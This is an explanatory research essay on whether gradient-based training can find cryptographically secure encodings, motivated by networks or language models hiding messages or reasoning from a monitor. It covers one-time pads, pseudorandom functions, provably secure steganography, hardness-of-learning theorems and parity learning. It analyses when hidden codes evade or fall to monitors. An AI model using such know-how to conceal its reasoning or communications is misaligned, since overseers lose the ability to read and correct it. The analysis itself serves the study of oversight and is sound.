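# Whether gradient-based training can discover cryptographically secure encodings

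## Secure codes, weak codes and what training would have to find

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights, that are adjusted automatically during training. When training rewards networks for getting information to each other past an observer, they sometimes develop a code, which is a rule that turns a message into a signal from which the intended reader can recover it. A single language model, a network that produces text piece by piece, can do something similar if training penalises certain content in its written reasoning while the model still needs that content to reach its answers. Cryptographers have exact standards for when a code is secure. It is an open question whether gradient-based training can find codes that meet those standards, or only codes that a competent analyst could detect or read.

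By convention, Alice sends the message, Bob receives it, and Eve, the eavesdropper, sees everything that passes between them. In work on language models, Eve is usually a monitor, meaning a program or second model that reads the text and flags or penalises some of it.

### Hiding the content and hiding the message

Steganography hides the existence of a message by embedding it in ordinary-looking output, called the cover, whereas encryption hides only what the message says. *Provably Secure Steganography*, by Hopper, Langford and von Ahn, traces the scientific study of the subject to 1983, when Gustavus Simmons described two prisoners who plan an escape through letters that a warden reads. The warden will put both in solitary confinement at any sign of a cipher, so encryption alone does not help them.

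A code can succeed at one of these tasks and fail at the other. Good ciphertext looks like random digits, and postal censors in the Second World War struck out long strings of digits without having to read them. Conversely, *Scales of AI Covert Communication* (Ding, Engels and Yang) gives the example of a message hidden in the least significant bits of an image's pixels. A person looking at the picture sees nothing odd, but anyone who thinks to extract those bits can read the message.

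### From fixed substitution to a short key

Bob must know something that Eve does not, or Eve could decode whatever Bob can. Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote in 1883 that a cipher should be able to fall into enemy hands without harm. Cryptographers now take this to mean that all the security should rest on a secret key shared by sender and receiver. *One-Time Pad and the Provable Security Mindset*, a chapter of Mike Rosulek's textbook *The Joy of Cryptography*, gives practical reasons for this. A hundred pairs of people can generate a hundred keys far more easily than they can invent a hundred ciphers, and outsiders can check a method for flaws only if it is public.

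This rule is hard for neural networks to meet, because the trained weights are the method. If the receiving network takes no separate key as input, anyone with a copy of the network can read every message, and the developer who runs the monitor will normally have one.

The weakest code is a fixed substitution, in which one symbol or word always stands for another. Eve can see when a message repeats, and she can build a dictionary from the meanings she learns by other routes. The slides for American University of Beirut's *Applied Cryptography* state that encryption that always turns the same message into the same ciphertext always fails chosen-plaintext security, the usual modern test.

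The test is a game. Eve picks two messages and receives an encryption of one of them, chosen by coin toss. She may also ask for encryptions of as many other messages as she likes, including the two candidates. The cipher passes if no efficient Eve can name the right message noticeably more often than half the time. Against a fixed substitution she asks for both encryptions, compares, and is right every time. The test is strict because partial leaks matter. Lecture slides from UMass list some facts that must stay hidden along with the text itself, such as whether two messages are equal, or the first bit of one of them. (The length of the message is allowed to show.)

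"Noticeably" also has an exact meaning. Eve's advantage is the amount by which her success exceeds chance, and security requires it to be negligible, meaning that for every constant c, it is smaller than 1/nᶜ once the key length n is large enough. This definition applies to a family of ciphers with increasingly long keys, but a trained network has a fixed size. Hopper and colleagues also use a concrete version that can apply to a single network, in which no observer who runs for at most t steps and makes at most q queries gains an advantage greater than ε.

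The Vigenère cipher is one step up from substitution. It shifts each letter of the message by an amount set by the matching letter of a keyword, repeating the keyword as needed. Counting letter frequencies across the whole ciphertext no longer works. But with a five-letter keyword, letters 1, 6, 11 and so on all shift by the same amount, so the ciphertext is five interleaved fixed substitutions, and with enough text Eve can solve each one by counting.

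The one-time pad removes the repetition. The key is a string of random bits as long as the message, and Alice combines the two by XOR, which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they agree. Take the message 1011 and the pad 0110. The ciphertext is 1101, and Bob XORs it with the pad to get 1011 back. Eve, who holds only 1101, has learned nothing. For each of the sixteen possible messages exactly one pad would have produced 1101, and all sixteen pads were equally likely. This is perfect secrecy: for any two messages m and m′ and any ciphertext c,

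Pr[Enc(k, m) = c] = Pr[Enc(k, m′) = c],

where the probability is over the choice of key k. Unlimited computing power does not help Eve here.

Now suppose that Alice uses the same pad for a second message, 0010.

| | Message | Pad | Ciphertext |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1011 | 0110 | 1101 |
| Second | 0010 | 0110 | 0100 |
| XOR of the two rows | 1001 | 0000 | 1001 |

When Eve XORs the two ciphertexts, the pad cancels and she gets 1001, the XOR of the two messages. This tells her that the messages differ in the first and last bits and agree in the middle two, which narrows the 256 possible pairs of messages to 16. If she guesses either message correctly, she can work out the other message and the pad.

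Reusing a pad on real text usually breaks the encryption. The Joy of Cryptography sets an exercise in which two ciphertexts under one pad hide either "alpha" and "bravo" or "delta" and "gamma". The first letters fit both pairs, because the XOR of a and b equals the XOR of d and g in the standard computer encoding, but the second letters fit only "alpha" and "bravo".

More than one rule for combining the key and message is secure, which matters if a network has to find one by chance. Addition modulo n is as secure as XOR. Bitwise AND does not work, because a message of all zeros encrypts to all zeros whatever the key. A signal can therefore depend on the key and still leak information about the message. The pad must also be uniformly random. If each pad bit is 1 with probability 0.6, Eve can flip every bit of the ciphertext and guess each message bit correctly 60% of the time.

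The drawback of the one-time pad is that encrypting a gigabyte of messages uses up a gigabyte of key. Practical ciphers avoid this with a pseudorandom function, or PRF. Bogdanov and Rosen's *Pseudorandom Functions* defines a PRF as a family of functions F, one for each key s, with two properties. Anyone who holds s can compute F_s(x) quickly. No efficient observer without s can tell F_s from a function whose outputs are all random, even by choosing inputs and looking at the outputs.

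To encrypt m, Alice picks a fresh random string r and sends the pair (r, F_s(r) ⊕ m), where ⊕ is XOR. Bob computes F_s(r) and XORs it with the second part to recover m. Sending r in the open does not weaken the cipher. If F_s were a truly random function, its value at r would be a fresh one-time pad, and Eve could only guess. If Eve did noticeably better against the real cipher, running Eve would be an efficient way to tell F_s from a random function, and by assumption none exists. The argument fails only if r repeats, because the pad is then reused, so r must be long enough to make repeats unlikely, or Alice must use a counter.

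Rosulek describes the effect as an enormous shared table of one-time pads. A 128-bit key stands in for a table of 2¹²⁸ entries that nobody writes down. This is why a short key can protect many messages and why a PRF is hard to learn from examples, which directly affects training.

Nobody has proved that PRFs exist. Bogdanov and Rosen state that they exist exactly when one-way functions do, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to invert. In practice people use ciphers such as AES, which Oregon State University's *Pseudorandom Functions*, an older edition of Rosulek's chapter, classes as a conjectured PRF. AES is trusted because cryptographers have attacked it since 1998 and their best methods are barely faster than trying every key.

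To protect many messages with one short key, a network must compute something like a pseudorandom function, and it also needs a random input or a counter. Without either, the same message and key always produce the same output, so the network fails the chosen-plaintext test however complex its function is. A network that receives a new random key for every message has a much easier task, because it only needs to XOR the message with the key.

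### When the signal must look ordinary

Steganography needs a different standard, because the question is whether Eve can tell a signal with a message in it from one without. Yan and Murawaki (2026), in *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding*, set out the two in common use. Christian Cachin's, from 1998, compares the distribution of innocent covers, P_c, with the distribution of signals that carry messages, P_s, by their Kullback–Leibler divergence:

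D(P_c‖P_s) = Σ P_c(x) log [P_c(x) / P_s(x)].

If this is zero the two distributions are identical and no statistical test can separate them, however much computing power Eve has.

Suppose a writer uses "big" 70% of the time and "large" 30% of the time, then starts hiding one random bit in each choice, with "big" for 0 and "large" for 1. The split becomes 50–50, and the divergence is about 0.12 bits per choice. Each sentence still reads well, but over a hundred choices Eve expects about 70 uses of "big" and finds about 50. That gap is more than four standard deviations, so she can detect the code without knowing what the words stand for.

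Imperfect hiding therefore becomes easier to detect the more it is used. *Information Forensics and Security*, a 2023 survey, states that as n grows, a sender of n images must keep the total payload proportional to √n to avoid near-certain detection. Sending a hundred times as many images allows only ten times as much hidden text.

The other standard, from Hopper and colleagues, limits Eve to efficient computation. She may sample innocent traffic freely, and may submit messages of her choice to a device that either hides them in traffic or ignores them and returns innocent traffic of the same length. The system is secure if every efficient Eve has negligible advantage in telling which device she has. Hopper and colleagues meet this standard with a PRF. For each bit of the message, Alice draws possible next pieces of ordinary traffic until she finds one that the keyed function maps to that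 bit, and sends it. If the function were truly random, the result would have exactly the distribution of ordinary traffic, so an Eve who can detect the hiding can also break the PRF. The journal version of *Provably Secure Steganography*, by Hopper, von Ahn and Langford, proves that secure hiding in this sense requires one-way functions and the ability to sample the cover, so the secure version of either task requires the same kind of mathematical object.

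Sampling the cover used to be the obstacle, because nobody has an exact model of human writing. Cachin told Quanta Magazine, in *Secret Messages Can Hide in AI-Generated Media*, that perfect hiding in human text "is not feasible". It is possible in a language model's output, because the model explicitly computes the probability of each next piece of text. *Computing Low-Entropy Couplings for Large-Support Distributions* (2024) identifies a minimum-entropy coupling as the pairing of messages with outputs that carries the most information without changing the output distribution.

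### Training by gradient and by reward

Gradient-based training starts from a loss, a number that measures how badly the network did on a batch of examples. The gradient gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. Training moves every weight w a small step the other way, w ← w − η ∂L/∂w, where η is the step size, and repeats this many thousands of times. In one experiment by Ding and colleagues, Alice and Bob train against a third network, Eve, and their loss is the share of message bits that Bob gets wrong minus the share that Eve gets wrong. A one-time pad has a loss of 0 − 0.5 = −0.5, since Bob makes no errors and Eve gets half the bits wrong. The method needs a loss that changes smoothly with the weights, but rounding outputs to 0 or 1 makes them jump, so the experimenters used an approximation that lets gradients pass through the rounding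 step.

Often no such loss is available. In reinforcement learning, the model samples an output, and the only feedback for training is that output's score. In the simplest form, each update makes outputs that scored above average more likely and the rest less likely. If the model never samples anything like a working cipher, training cannot reinforce one.

In both cases the training signal comes from the particular observer in the loop. Chosen-plaintext security is a claim about every efficient observer, including those nobody has built. Saying that a monitor failed to detect a code is a much weaker claim, about one program's performance on one quantity of text. A monitor that reads each document separately will never catch the big/large code, but a page of counting across documents will. One successful observer is enough to refute a claim of security, but no number of failed ones can establish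 it. *A Graduate Course in Applied Cryptography* (Boneh and Shoup, 2016) warns that no amount of unit testing will uncover a vulnerability in a cryptosystem. Establishing chosen-plaintext security takes an argument like the one for the PRF cipher, which reduces security against every efficient observer to an assumption about a single function. Even then, the argument covers only the attacks that the definition allows.

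### Three senses of "discover"

"Discover" can mean at least three things here. A network may find a scheme from random initialization, with no examples of ciphers to copy. A language model pretrained on plenty of text about cryptography may select a scheme it has already learned, in which case further training only has to make an existing ability more likely to appear. Or designers may build the scheme into the loss, the data or part of the network, and training then fits it. Success in this last case shows that a network can carry out a secure code, but it is poor evidence that a network would find one on its own.

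Ding and colleagues tested whether models could find the one-time pad in three settings. Small networks with random initial weights failed to find it even for one-bit messages. When the researchers fixed either the sender or the receiver to compute XOR, the other network learned to match. In the third setting, two language models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, had to agree on a way to encrypt a number under a shared key, with no feedback except whether each attempt had worked. They settled on XOR and modular arithmetic, among other rules, and the best pairings passed 90% success within 20 rounds. The language models saw their earlier attempts in the prompt, but their weights did not change. They could evidently produce the scheme, but the trials leave open whether gradient-based training would select it.

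## What the hardness of learning pseudorandom functions does and does not rule out

The hardness of learning pseudorandom functions does not rule out Alice and Bob finding a secure code through training. Protecting many messages with one short key takes something like a pseudorandom function, and a theorem with a short proof shows that nobody can efficiently learn a pseudorandom function from examples. Training a network is learning from examples, but the theorem concerns a learner who tries to copy a function that someone else has picked and kept secret. Eve is in that position, whereas Alice and Bob can pick their own function.

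### The theorem and its proof

Long before anyone defined pseudorandom functions, Alan Turing claimed to have put a small program on a Manchester computer that took any sixteen-figure number and returned another. In the same remark, which Bogdanov and Rosen use as an epigraph, he defied anyone to predict from the program's outputs what it would return for a number they had not tried.

In today's terms the program is a function F_s with a secret key s. A learner is any efficient procedure that collects examples of the form (x, F_s(x)) and then predicts the function's value at a new input. Take the case where the output is a single bit, so that guessing succeeds half the time. Suppose that some learner L succeeds with probability ½ + ε at a random new input. Bogdanov and Rosen show how to use L to tell F_s from a function R whose outputs are all random:

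1. A tester receives a sealed box that computes either F_s or R. She runs L and answers its requests for examples by querying the box.
2. She draws one more input x* at random, asks L for a prediction, and gets the true value from the box.
3. She declares the box pseudorandom if the two agree and random if they differ.

If the box holds F_s, the two agree with probability ½ + ε. If it holds R, the value at x* is a coin toss unconnected with the examples, so they agree half the time. The exception is when x* happens to be an input that L has already seen. Inputs have k bits, and a learner that runs for t steps has seen at most t of the 2ᵏ possible inputs, so this adds at most t/2ᵏ. The tester's advantage is therefore at least

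ε − t/2ᵏ.

With 128-bit inputs and a learner that runs for 2⁴⁰ steps (about a trillion), the correction is 2⁻⁸⁸, so a learner that is right 51% of the time would give the tester an advantage of almost exactly 1%. By definition, no efficient tester has a noticeable advantage against a pseudorandom function, so no such learner exists.

The proof doesn't depend on how L works, so L could be gradient descent on a network of any architecture, or a method nobody has invented yet, as long as training and prediction together take a feasible amount of time. L may also choose which inputs to query. If it gets only random inputs, the same proof works for weak pseudorandom functions, which need to look random only at randomly chosen inputs.

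L also has enough data. Bogdanov and Rosen point out that a number of examples proportional to the key length is enough in principle. With a 128-bit key, each one-bit output eliminates about half of the remaining wrong keys, so after 150 outputs the chance that any wrong key still fits is about one in four million. Eve then has enough information to identify the key, but no efficient way to use it.

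The result concerns L's average success over keys. L is fixed before the key is drawn at random, so it can be designed for the family of functions but not for the particular member it must learn. A learner with a thousand keys built in would succeed on those thousand and fail on practically all the others. The theorem doesn't rule out learning any single fixed function, because some learner has that function built in and needs no examples.

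The converse of the theorem fails in general, so a function that resists prediction may still make a bad cipher. Suppose F′_s(x) is a 0 followed by the bits of F_s(x). Nobody can predict the whole output, but if Alice uses F′_s to make pads, the first bit of every message is sent unencrypted.

### From circuits to neural networks

*How to Construct Random Functions* (Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali, 1983) showed how to build pseudorandom functions from one-way functions. Bogdanov and Rosen explain the construction as a walk down a binary tree. It uses a generator G that stretches an n-bit random seed into 2n bits that look random. To evaluate the function at 010, one applies G to the key and keeps the left half of the output, applies G to that half and keeps the right, then applies G again and keeps the left. For k-bit inputs the tree has 2ᵏ leaves, but each evaluation follows only one path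 from the root to a leaf.

Leslie Valiant's 1984 paper introduced the standard theory of efficient learning, in which a learner must, with high probability, find a rule that is right on nearly all new examples. Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, recounts that Valiant's paper already used pseudorandom functions as examples of functions that a learner has enough data to learn but not enough time. It follows that no efficient algorithm can learn every function that a reasonably small Boolean circuit computes. Later researchers studied how simple the circuits must be for efficient learning to become possible.

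Michael Kearns and Valiant took their hard functions from public-key encryption. In a simple version of RSA, anyone can encrypt x by computing x³ mod N, but recovering x from the result is assumed to be infeasible without the factors of N. Eve can therefore make her own training data by picking values of x, encrypting them, and recording each encrypted value as the input and its x as the correct answer. If she could learn to decrypt from those examples, she would have broken RSA.

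Decrypting means raising the ciphertext y to a secret power d, which seems to need a deep circuit. Kearns and Valiant avoided this by giving the learner y², y⁴, y⁸ and so on as extra inputs. These don't help the learner, which could have computed them itself. But the circuit now only has to multiply the powers that match the 1s in d's binary form, so its depth is logarithmic in the input length. In 1993, Michael Kharitonov showed that even constant-depth circuits are hard to learn on uniformly random inputs, under a stronger assumption about factoring.

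Daniely and Vardi (2021), in *From Local Pseudorandom Generators to Hardness of Learning*, extended this line of work to shallow networks of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. They rely on an assumption about a kind of generator that Oded Goldreich proposed in 2000. Each output bit depends on only a fixed number of seed bits, whose positions are chosen at random and made public, and the output is much longer than the seed. In the learning problem, the seed acts as the secret key, each example lists the seed positions that determine one output bit, and the label is that bit. The assumption is mild in one respect, since it only requires that no efficient test can distinguish the output from random bits with an advantage above one third.

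Hardness on bit strings does not automatically carry over to networks with real-valued inputs. *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* (Chen, Gollakota and colleagues, 2022) explains how Daniely and Vardi extend it. They start with a random bit string x and its label y = f(x). For each bit, they draw the magnitude of a Gaussian number at random and use the bit to set its sign, which gives a Gaussian vector z. The new target is ReLU(f(sign(z)) − bad(z)), where bad(z) is large if some coordinate is too close to zero for a continuous network to compute its sign. Because f(sign(z)) = y, the new label can be computed from y and z without knowing f. So a learner for networks on Gaussian inputs would also learn f.

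Chen and colleagues made the conversion more efficient and replaced the assumption with Learning with Rounding. In this problem, the secret is a vector s, and each example gives a random vector a and the inner product of a and s modulo some number q, rounded to a coarser scale. They also proved a result for learners who may query the network on any input.

| Result | Assumption | What no efficient algorithm can learn | Examples |
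|---|---|---|---|
| Valiant | One-way functions exist | All polynomial-size Boolean circuits | Inputs of the learner's choice |
| Kearns and Valiant | Inverting RSA, or factoring certain products of two primes, is hard | Logarithmic-depth circuits, finite automata, constant-depth majority circuits | Random |
| Kharitonov | Such factoring is hard even in sub-exponential time | Constant-depth AND/OR/NOT circuits | Inputs of the learner's choice |
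| Daniely and Vardi | A local generator with much longer output than seed exists | ReLU networks of depth 2 on arbitrary inputs, and of depth 3 on Gaussian inputs | Random |
| Chen and colleagues | Learning with Rounding is hard even in quasi-polynomial time | ReLU networks with two hidden layers on Gaussian inputs | Random |
| Chen and colleagues | Either of two standard assumptions, decisional Diffie–Hellman or Learning with Errors | ReLU networks of some constant depth on Gaussian inputs | Inputs of the learner's choice |

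All of these results are necessarily conditional because, as Servedio notes, an efficient algorithm could learn every one of these classes if P equalled NP. The two Gaussian results of Chen and colleagues are also weaker than a cryptographer would want, because they show only that a learner cannot get its error below some small threshold. They do not rule out a learner that predicts moderately well, which would be enough to break a cipher.

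### The learner in the theorem is Eve

The cipher from the last section sends (r, F_s(r) ⊕ m). If Eve learns m some other way, she can XOR it out to recover F_s(r), which gives her one training example. A monitor trained on a million intercepted signals and their true meanings has a million such examples. By the theorem, it still does no better on the next signal than guessing from context, and no feasible amount of extra data or computing will change that.

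Bogdanov and Rosen show that if no test of size t + ℓt has an advantage above ε against F_s, then an eavesdropper of size t can tell the encryptions of two messages apart with an advantage of at most 2ε + t/2ᵏ. Here ℓ is the length of the message, and size is the number of gates in a circuit. The proof needs only a weak pseudorandom function, because Alice draws r at random and Eve cannot influence it. This makes Alice and Bob's task somewhat easier than the full definition suggests.

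The guarantee applies only when the monitor lacks the key and the code is pseudorandom. Failed attacks by trained networks do not show that a code is pseudorandom. For example, *On the Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Single Periodic Neurons* (Song, Zadik and Bruna, 2021) studies the function cos(2πγ⟨w, x⟩), where the secret w is a direction in d dimensions and γ is a high frequency. Earlier work had shown that gradient-based methods fail to learn this function, even from exact examples, but the paper gives an algorithm based on lattice reduction that learns it from d + 1 examples.

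The attack is guaranteed to work only if errors in the outputs are no larger than roughly e^(−d³). For d = 10, this requires outputs correct to hundreds of decimal places, while ordinary computer arithmetic keeps between seven and sixteen digits. Song and colleagues prove that with moderate noise on the outputs, learning the function is as hard as lattice problems that cryptographers believe even quantum computers could not solve. The function's security therefore depends on its numerical precision, but an experimenter who attacked it only with gradient-trained networks would see no difference between the near-exact and noisy cases.

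Hardness also depends on which inputs occur. *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* (Kiani, Wang and Weber, 2024) studies data that lies on a low-dimensional surface inside a larger space. If a manageable number of samples covers the surface, a learner can predict a moderately sized network of constant depth by interpolating between examples. If the surface passes through exponentially many corners of the space, learning stays hard. For a code, this suggests that Eve can attack a sender whose inputs vary little, since she can fill in a table. (The term t/2ᵏ in the proof covers the extreme case. With 16-bit inputs, the table has only 65,536 entries.) The standard cipher prevents this attack with a long random r, but a trained sender would have to learn to use such an input.

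### Alice and Bob have no target to match

In the second step of the proof, the tester checks L's prediction against a value fixed before L started. Alice and Bob are not checked against a fixed answer, because their loss rewards any pair of networks for which Bob recovers the message and Eve does not, whichever function the pair learns. This contrast is a direct inference from the proof, but the sources on learning theory do not discuss pairs of networks trained together.

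Many functions would be secure, but that does not mean one is easy to find. Bogdanov and Rosen consider a family of 2ⁿ functions picked at random from all possible functions. With overwhelming probability, a random member of this family looks like a random function, but it has only a negligible chance of being efficiently computable. By contrast, every function that a network of reasonable size computes is efficiently computable, but nobody knows what share of the functions that training tends to reach is pseudorandom.

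The theorem does apply to Bob if his training starts after Alice's has finished. If Alice's weights are frozen with her secret built into them, and Bob learns only from her signals and their correct meanings, he is in the same position as Eve. He will then fail as she does if Alice's code is secure. This is consistent with the experiment in which Ding, Engels and Yang fixed one side to compute XOR and the other side learned to match it, because both networks received the key as an input and XOR is a simple public rule.

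A pair might also train together without a separate key, so that the secret lies entirely in the weights. The definition of a pseudorandom function allows this, since the key may come from any distribution, including the one that training produces over weights. But Bob's final weights are determined by his initial weights and the data and random choices used to train him, so an Eve who has recorded all of these can rerun his training and get a copy of him. A pair without a key can therefore keep secrets only from someone who did not see how training began or proceeded, which usually rules out keeping them from the developer. No source makes this argument about the learning theorem.

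### A public algorithm that takes the key as an input

A network that follows Kerckhoffs's rule takes the key s as an input and computes a fixed function F(s, x) that is the same for everyone. Only the current value of s is secret. Bogdanov and Rosen remark that it makes no sense to require a single fixed function to be pseudorandom.

The theorem does not cover training a network to compute F(s, x), because each example would give the learner the key along with the input and output. An engineer who has read the AES specification can write the cipher into the weights by hand, without any examples, so no theorem of this type could show that every learner must fail to learn the function.

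Training can still fail to find a function that an engineer could write down. Suppose a family of ciphers differs only in a long list of internal constants u, and cipher u computes H_u(s, x), where H_u is a pseudorandom function with u as its key and the pair (s, x) as its input. Anyone who has u can write H_u into a network. But if a trainer has only triples (s, x, H_u(s, x)), the original theorem applies with u as the secret, so general-purpose training fails for nearly every u, even though the triples include the cipher's key s. (This construction applies the theorem directly, although none of the sources on learning spells it out.) The theorem does not determine whether training would also fail on AES, which has specific and fairly tidy constants.

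### Size is not the obstacle

Pseudorandom functions do not require enormous circuits, which trained networks might be too small to contain. The tree construction of Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali is deep, since a 128-bit input takes 128 sequential applications of G, but much shallower functions exist. *Number Theoretic Constructions of Efficient Pseudo Random Functions*, by Moni Naor and Omer Reingold, gives one construction whose security rests on the difficulty of factoring and another that rests on the Diffie–Hellman assumption. Servedio reports that if factoring is hard, circuits with only five layers of majority gates can compute pseudorandom functions. These circuits get wider, but not deeper, as the key grows.

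A majority gate outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1, which is close to what a single artificial neuron does. Two ReLU units can compute it. If S is the number of inputs that are 1 and θ is the threshold, then ReLU(S − θ + 1) − ReLU(S − θ) equals 1 when S is at least θ and 0 otherwise. Five layers of majority gates therefore translate into a ReLU network with five hidden layers, which is very shallow compared with a modern language model.

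Oliveira and Santhanam (2016) explain in *Conspiracies between Learning Algorithms, Circuit Lower Bounds and Pseudorandomness* that a learner who chooses the inputs can learn constant-depth circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates, even with extra gates that count modulo a prime, in quasi-polynomial time, which grows only a little faster than a polynomial. With threshold gates instead, cryptographic assumptions rule out learning even in sub-exponential time. The paper also proves a dichotomy for typical classes of circuits: either the class contains functions that no circuit of sub-exponential size can distinguish from random ones, or learners of about that size can learn the whole class. Both sides of the result allow a separately designed circuit for each input length. The dichotomy is of limited use to Eve, because knowing that Alice's network belongs to a class containing pseudorandom functions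 does not tell her whether Alice's own function is one of them.

The rounding functions that Chen and colleagues use are even shallower. A single hidden layer can compute them on strings of bits if the secret vector s is stored in the weights. The assumption is that their outputs look random at random inputs, which is the weak kind of pseudorandomness that the standard cipher needs. An Eve who could choose the inputs would break the functions by probing one coordinate of s at a time, but in that cipher Alice chooses the inputs.

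Chen and colleagues do not treat the case where the key is an input, but it seems to require only one more layer. The product of two bits a and b is ReLU(a + b − 1), so a first hidden layer can multiply the bits of the key with the bits of the random vector. A second can then reduce the weighted sum modulo q and round it, which takes a manageable number of units because q is only polynomially large. Chen and colleagues note that exactly how shallow a full pseudorandom function can be is a longstanding open question, but a network of quite ordinary size can clearly compute one.

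### Reaching a matching pair

The remaining difficulty is that Alice and Bob start with networks that do not match and have to arrive at a pair that does. Suppose Alice already encrypts with a pseudorandom function and Bob receives both her signal and the key. As long as Bob's network ignores the key, it computes something Eve could compute too, so by the theorem it can do no better than guess. His error therefore stays at 50%, however his weights change, until the key starts to influence his output in a useful way. This is again an inference from the theorem, and it holds for every architecture and training method.

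Alice has a related problem. While Bob cannot decrypt, she can reduce his error most easily by using a simpler code that he can read without the key, but Eve can then learn to read it too. Alice and Bob would have to move away from such a code together, because each one's change helps only if the other changes too.

How hard it is to learn to use a shared key depends on whether using it partly correctly lowers the training loss. With a one-time pad it does, because each message bit has its own key bit. A Bob who has learned to undo the XOR in the first position gets that bit right regardless of the others, so training can add positions one at a time. In a practical cipher such as AES, every output bit depends on the whole key, so a decoder that handles most of the key correctly will usually still produce noise. Even with the pad, neither party can learn a single XOR in partial steps. A single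 XOR is the smallest example of a parity, which is the XOR of a chosen subset of bits. For parities, researchers have proved that gradients can carry very little information about the right subset.

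## Which keyed functions gradient descent can reach

A partly right guess at a parity scores no better than a completely wrong one, so gradient descent gets little information about which bits to use. Suppose the target is the XOR of 20 particular bits out of 256, where every bit is an independent coin toss. A network that computes the XOR of 19 of the right bits and one wrong bit agrees with the target exactly half the time, as does a network that has all 20 bits wrong.

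The reason is easier to see with bits written as +1 and −1 instead of 0 and 1. XOR then becomes multiplication, and the parity over a set S of positions is the product χ_S(x) of the bits in S. If two parities are multiplied together, every shared bit cancels, because its square is 1. What remains is the parity of the bits that belong to only one of the two sets, and this is +1 as often as −1. So

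E[χ_S(x) χ_T(x)] = 0 whenever S ≠ T,

where E is the average over random inputs. Any two different parities are therefore uncorrelated, however much their sets overlap.

### The gradient is nearly the same for every target

Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, used this fact to bound how much a gradient can depend on the target. Let H be a collection of mutually uncorrelated functions, each with a mean square of at most 1. One of them, h, labels the data. A network with weights w outputs p_w(x), and its loss is the average of ½(p_w(x) − h(x))². Write g(x) for the derivative of the output with respect to the weights, and let G² be an upper limit on the average squared length of g(x). Now hold w fixed, draw h at random from H, and ask how far the gradient typically lies from its average over all the possible targets. The mean squared distance,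 which is the variance of the gradient, satisfies

Var ≤ G²/|H|,

where |H| is the number of functions in the collection. The proof is short:

1. The gradient of the loss is E[p_w(x) g(x)] − E[h(x) g(x)]. The first term does not involve h, so all the information about the target is in the second term, which lists the correlations between h and each component g_j of g.
2. The variance is therefore at most the average, over the functions in H, of the sum of the squares of these correlations.
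3. The functions in H behave like perpendicular axes. A vector's squared components along perpendicular axes cannot add up to more than its squared length, so for each j, the squared correlations of g_j with all the functions in H add up to at most E[g_j(x)²].
4. Dividing by |H| to get the average, and then adding over j, gives at most E‖g(x)‖²/|H|, which is at most G²/|H|.

Each component of g can have only a fixed total correlation with the targets, so the average correlation per target falls as the number of targets grows. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove the same bound for a broad class of classification losses. The bound holds for any differentiable network, so extra layers do not help unless they increase G enormously.

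There are 2ᵈ parities on d bits, so for a random parity the variance is at most G²/2ᵈ. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer of 10d ReLU units, which is wide enough to represent any parity on d bits. As d increased, accuracy after a given amount of training fell. At around d = 30, where there are about a billion possible parities, the network did no better than guessing in a reasonable time.

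The bound assumes that the target is random and the inputs are uniform, and a trainer may be able to change either condition. The parity of all d bits is a single known function instead of a random one, and a suitable recurrent network can learn it. If each input bit has an average of μ instead of 0, two parities whose sets differ in two positions have a correlation of μ², so a guess scores better when it is nearly correct. Cipher keys must be uniform in use, but a designer could start training with biased ones.

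The bound alone does not prove that training fails, because the gradient still carries a small signal. The formal result assumes that each gradient has some error, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that an error far below machine precision is enough. This result belongs to the theory of statistical queries. A statistical-query algorithm chooses functions of an example and its label and receives only their average values, accurate to within a tolerance, rather than individual examples. The gradient of the average loss is a list of such averages. No algorithm of this kind can learn random parities without an exponential number of queries or exponentially precise answers.

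### What a sparse parity costs

If the target involves only k of the n input bits, the collection is much smaller. There are n(n − 1)…(n − k + 1)/k! sets of size k, which grows as nᵏ for fixed k. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, trained networks on these sparse parities and found that the number of training steps grew as n to a power proportional to k, roughly in line with this count. They tested n = 10, 20 and 30 with k = 2, 3 and 4, using 15 main configurations that ranged from ordinary ReLU networks to a single neuron with a sinusoidal response. For every combination of n, k, architecture, batch size and loss function, at least one step size led to perfect accuracy within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of the runs.

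This is close to the best that a statistical-query algorithm can do, since Barak and colleagues cite a lower bound of order nᵏ queries when the answers have constant noise, though about k log n examples contain enough information to identify the set. The growth rate also increased on larger instances, so extrapolating from 30 bits probably underestimates the computation required.

In most runs the error stayed near 50% for a long time and then dropped suddenly. Barak and colleagues show that the networks were making progress during the plateau, not searching at random. A random search would sometimes succeed unusually early by luck, but none of a million runs did. At the start of training, the gradient is slightly different for the relevant inputs than for the others, and repeated steps amplify this difference long before it affects the error. A flat error curve is therefore poor evidence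 that two networks have failed to find a code.

A 16-bit one-time pad has 32 input bits, 16 from the message and 16 from the key. Each ciphertext bit is the XOR of one message bit and one key bit, so it is a parity of 2 of the 32 input bits, and there are 32 × 31/2 = 496 candidate pairs. The table compares this with a parity of 20 of 256 bits.

| | One bit of the pad: 2 of 32 | 20 of 256 |
|---|---|---|
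| Candidate sets | 496 | about 2.8 × 10²⁹ |
| Limit on the typical size of the signal, √(G²/\|H\|) | G/22 | G/(5 × 10¹⁴) |
| Examples needed to identify the set, at minimum | 9 | 98 |

A gradient computed on a batch of B examples has a random error of about G/√B. Very roughly, the signal becomes distinguishable from this error once B approaches the number of candidates. Training can easily use a batch of 496 examples, but not one of 2.8 × 10²⁹. Testing that many candidates at a billion per second would take nearly nine trillion years. The pad is also very close in size to the instances with n = 30 and k = 2 that Barak and colleagues solved routinely.

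### The one-time pad and the short key

Suppose Alice already uses a one-time pad and Bob has to learn to decrypt. He receives 16 ciphertext bits and 16 key bits, and each message bit is the XOR of one of each, so he also has 496 candidate pairs to consider per message bit. Eve receives only the ciphertext, which is statistically independent of the message. For any function g of the ciphertext, the average of g times a message bit is zero, so the informative part of her expected gradient is zero for every network. She can memorise the examples she has seen, but that does not help her decrypt new ones.

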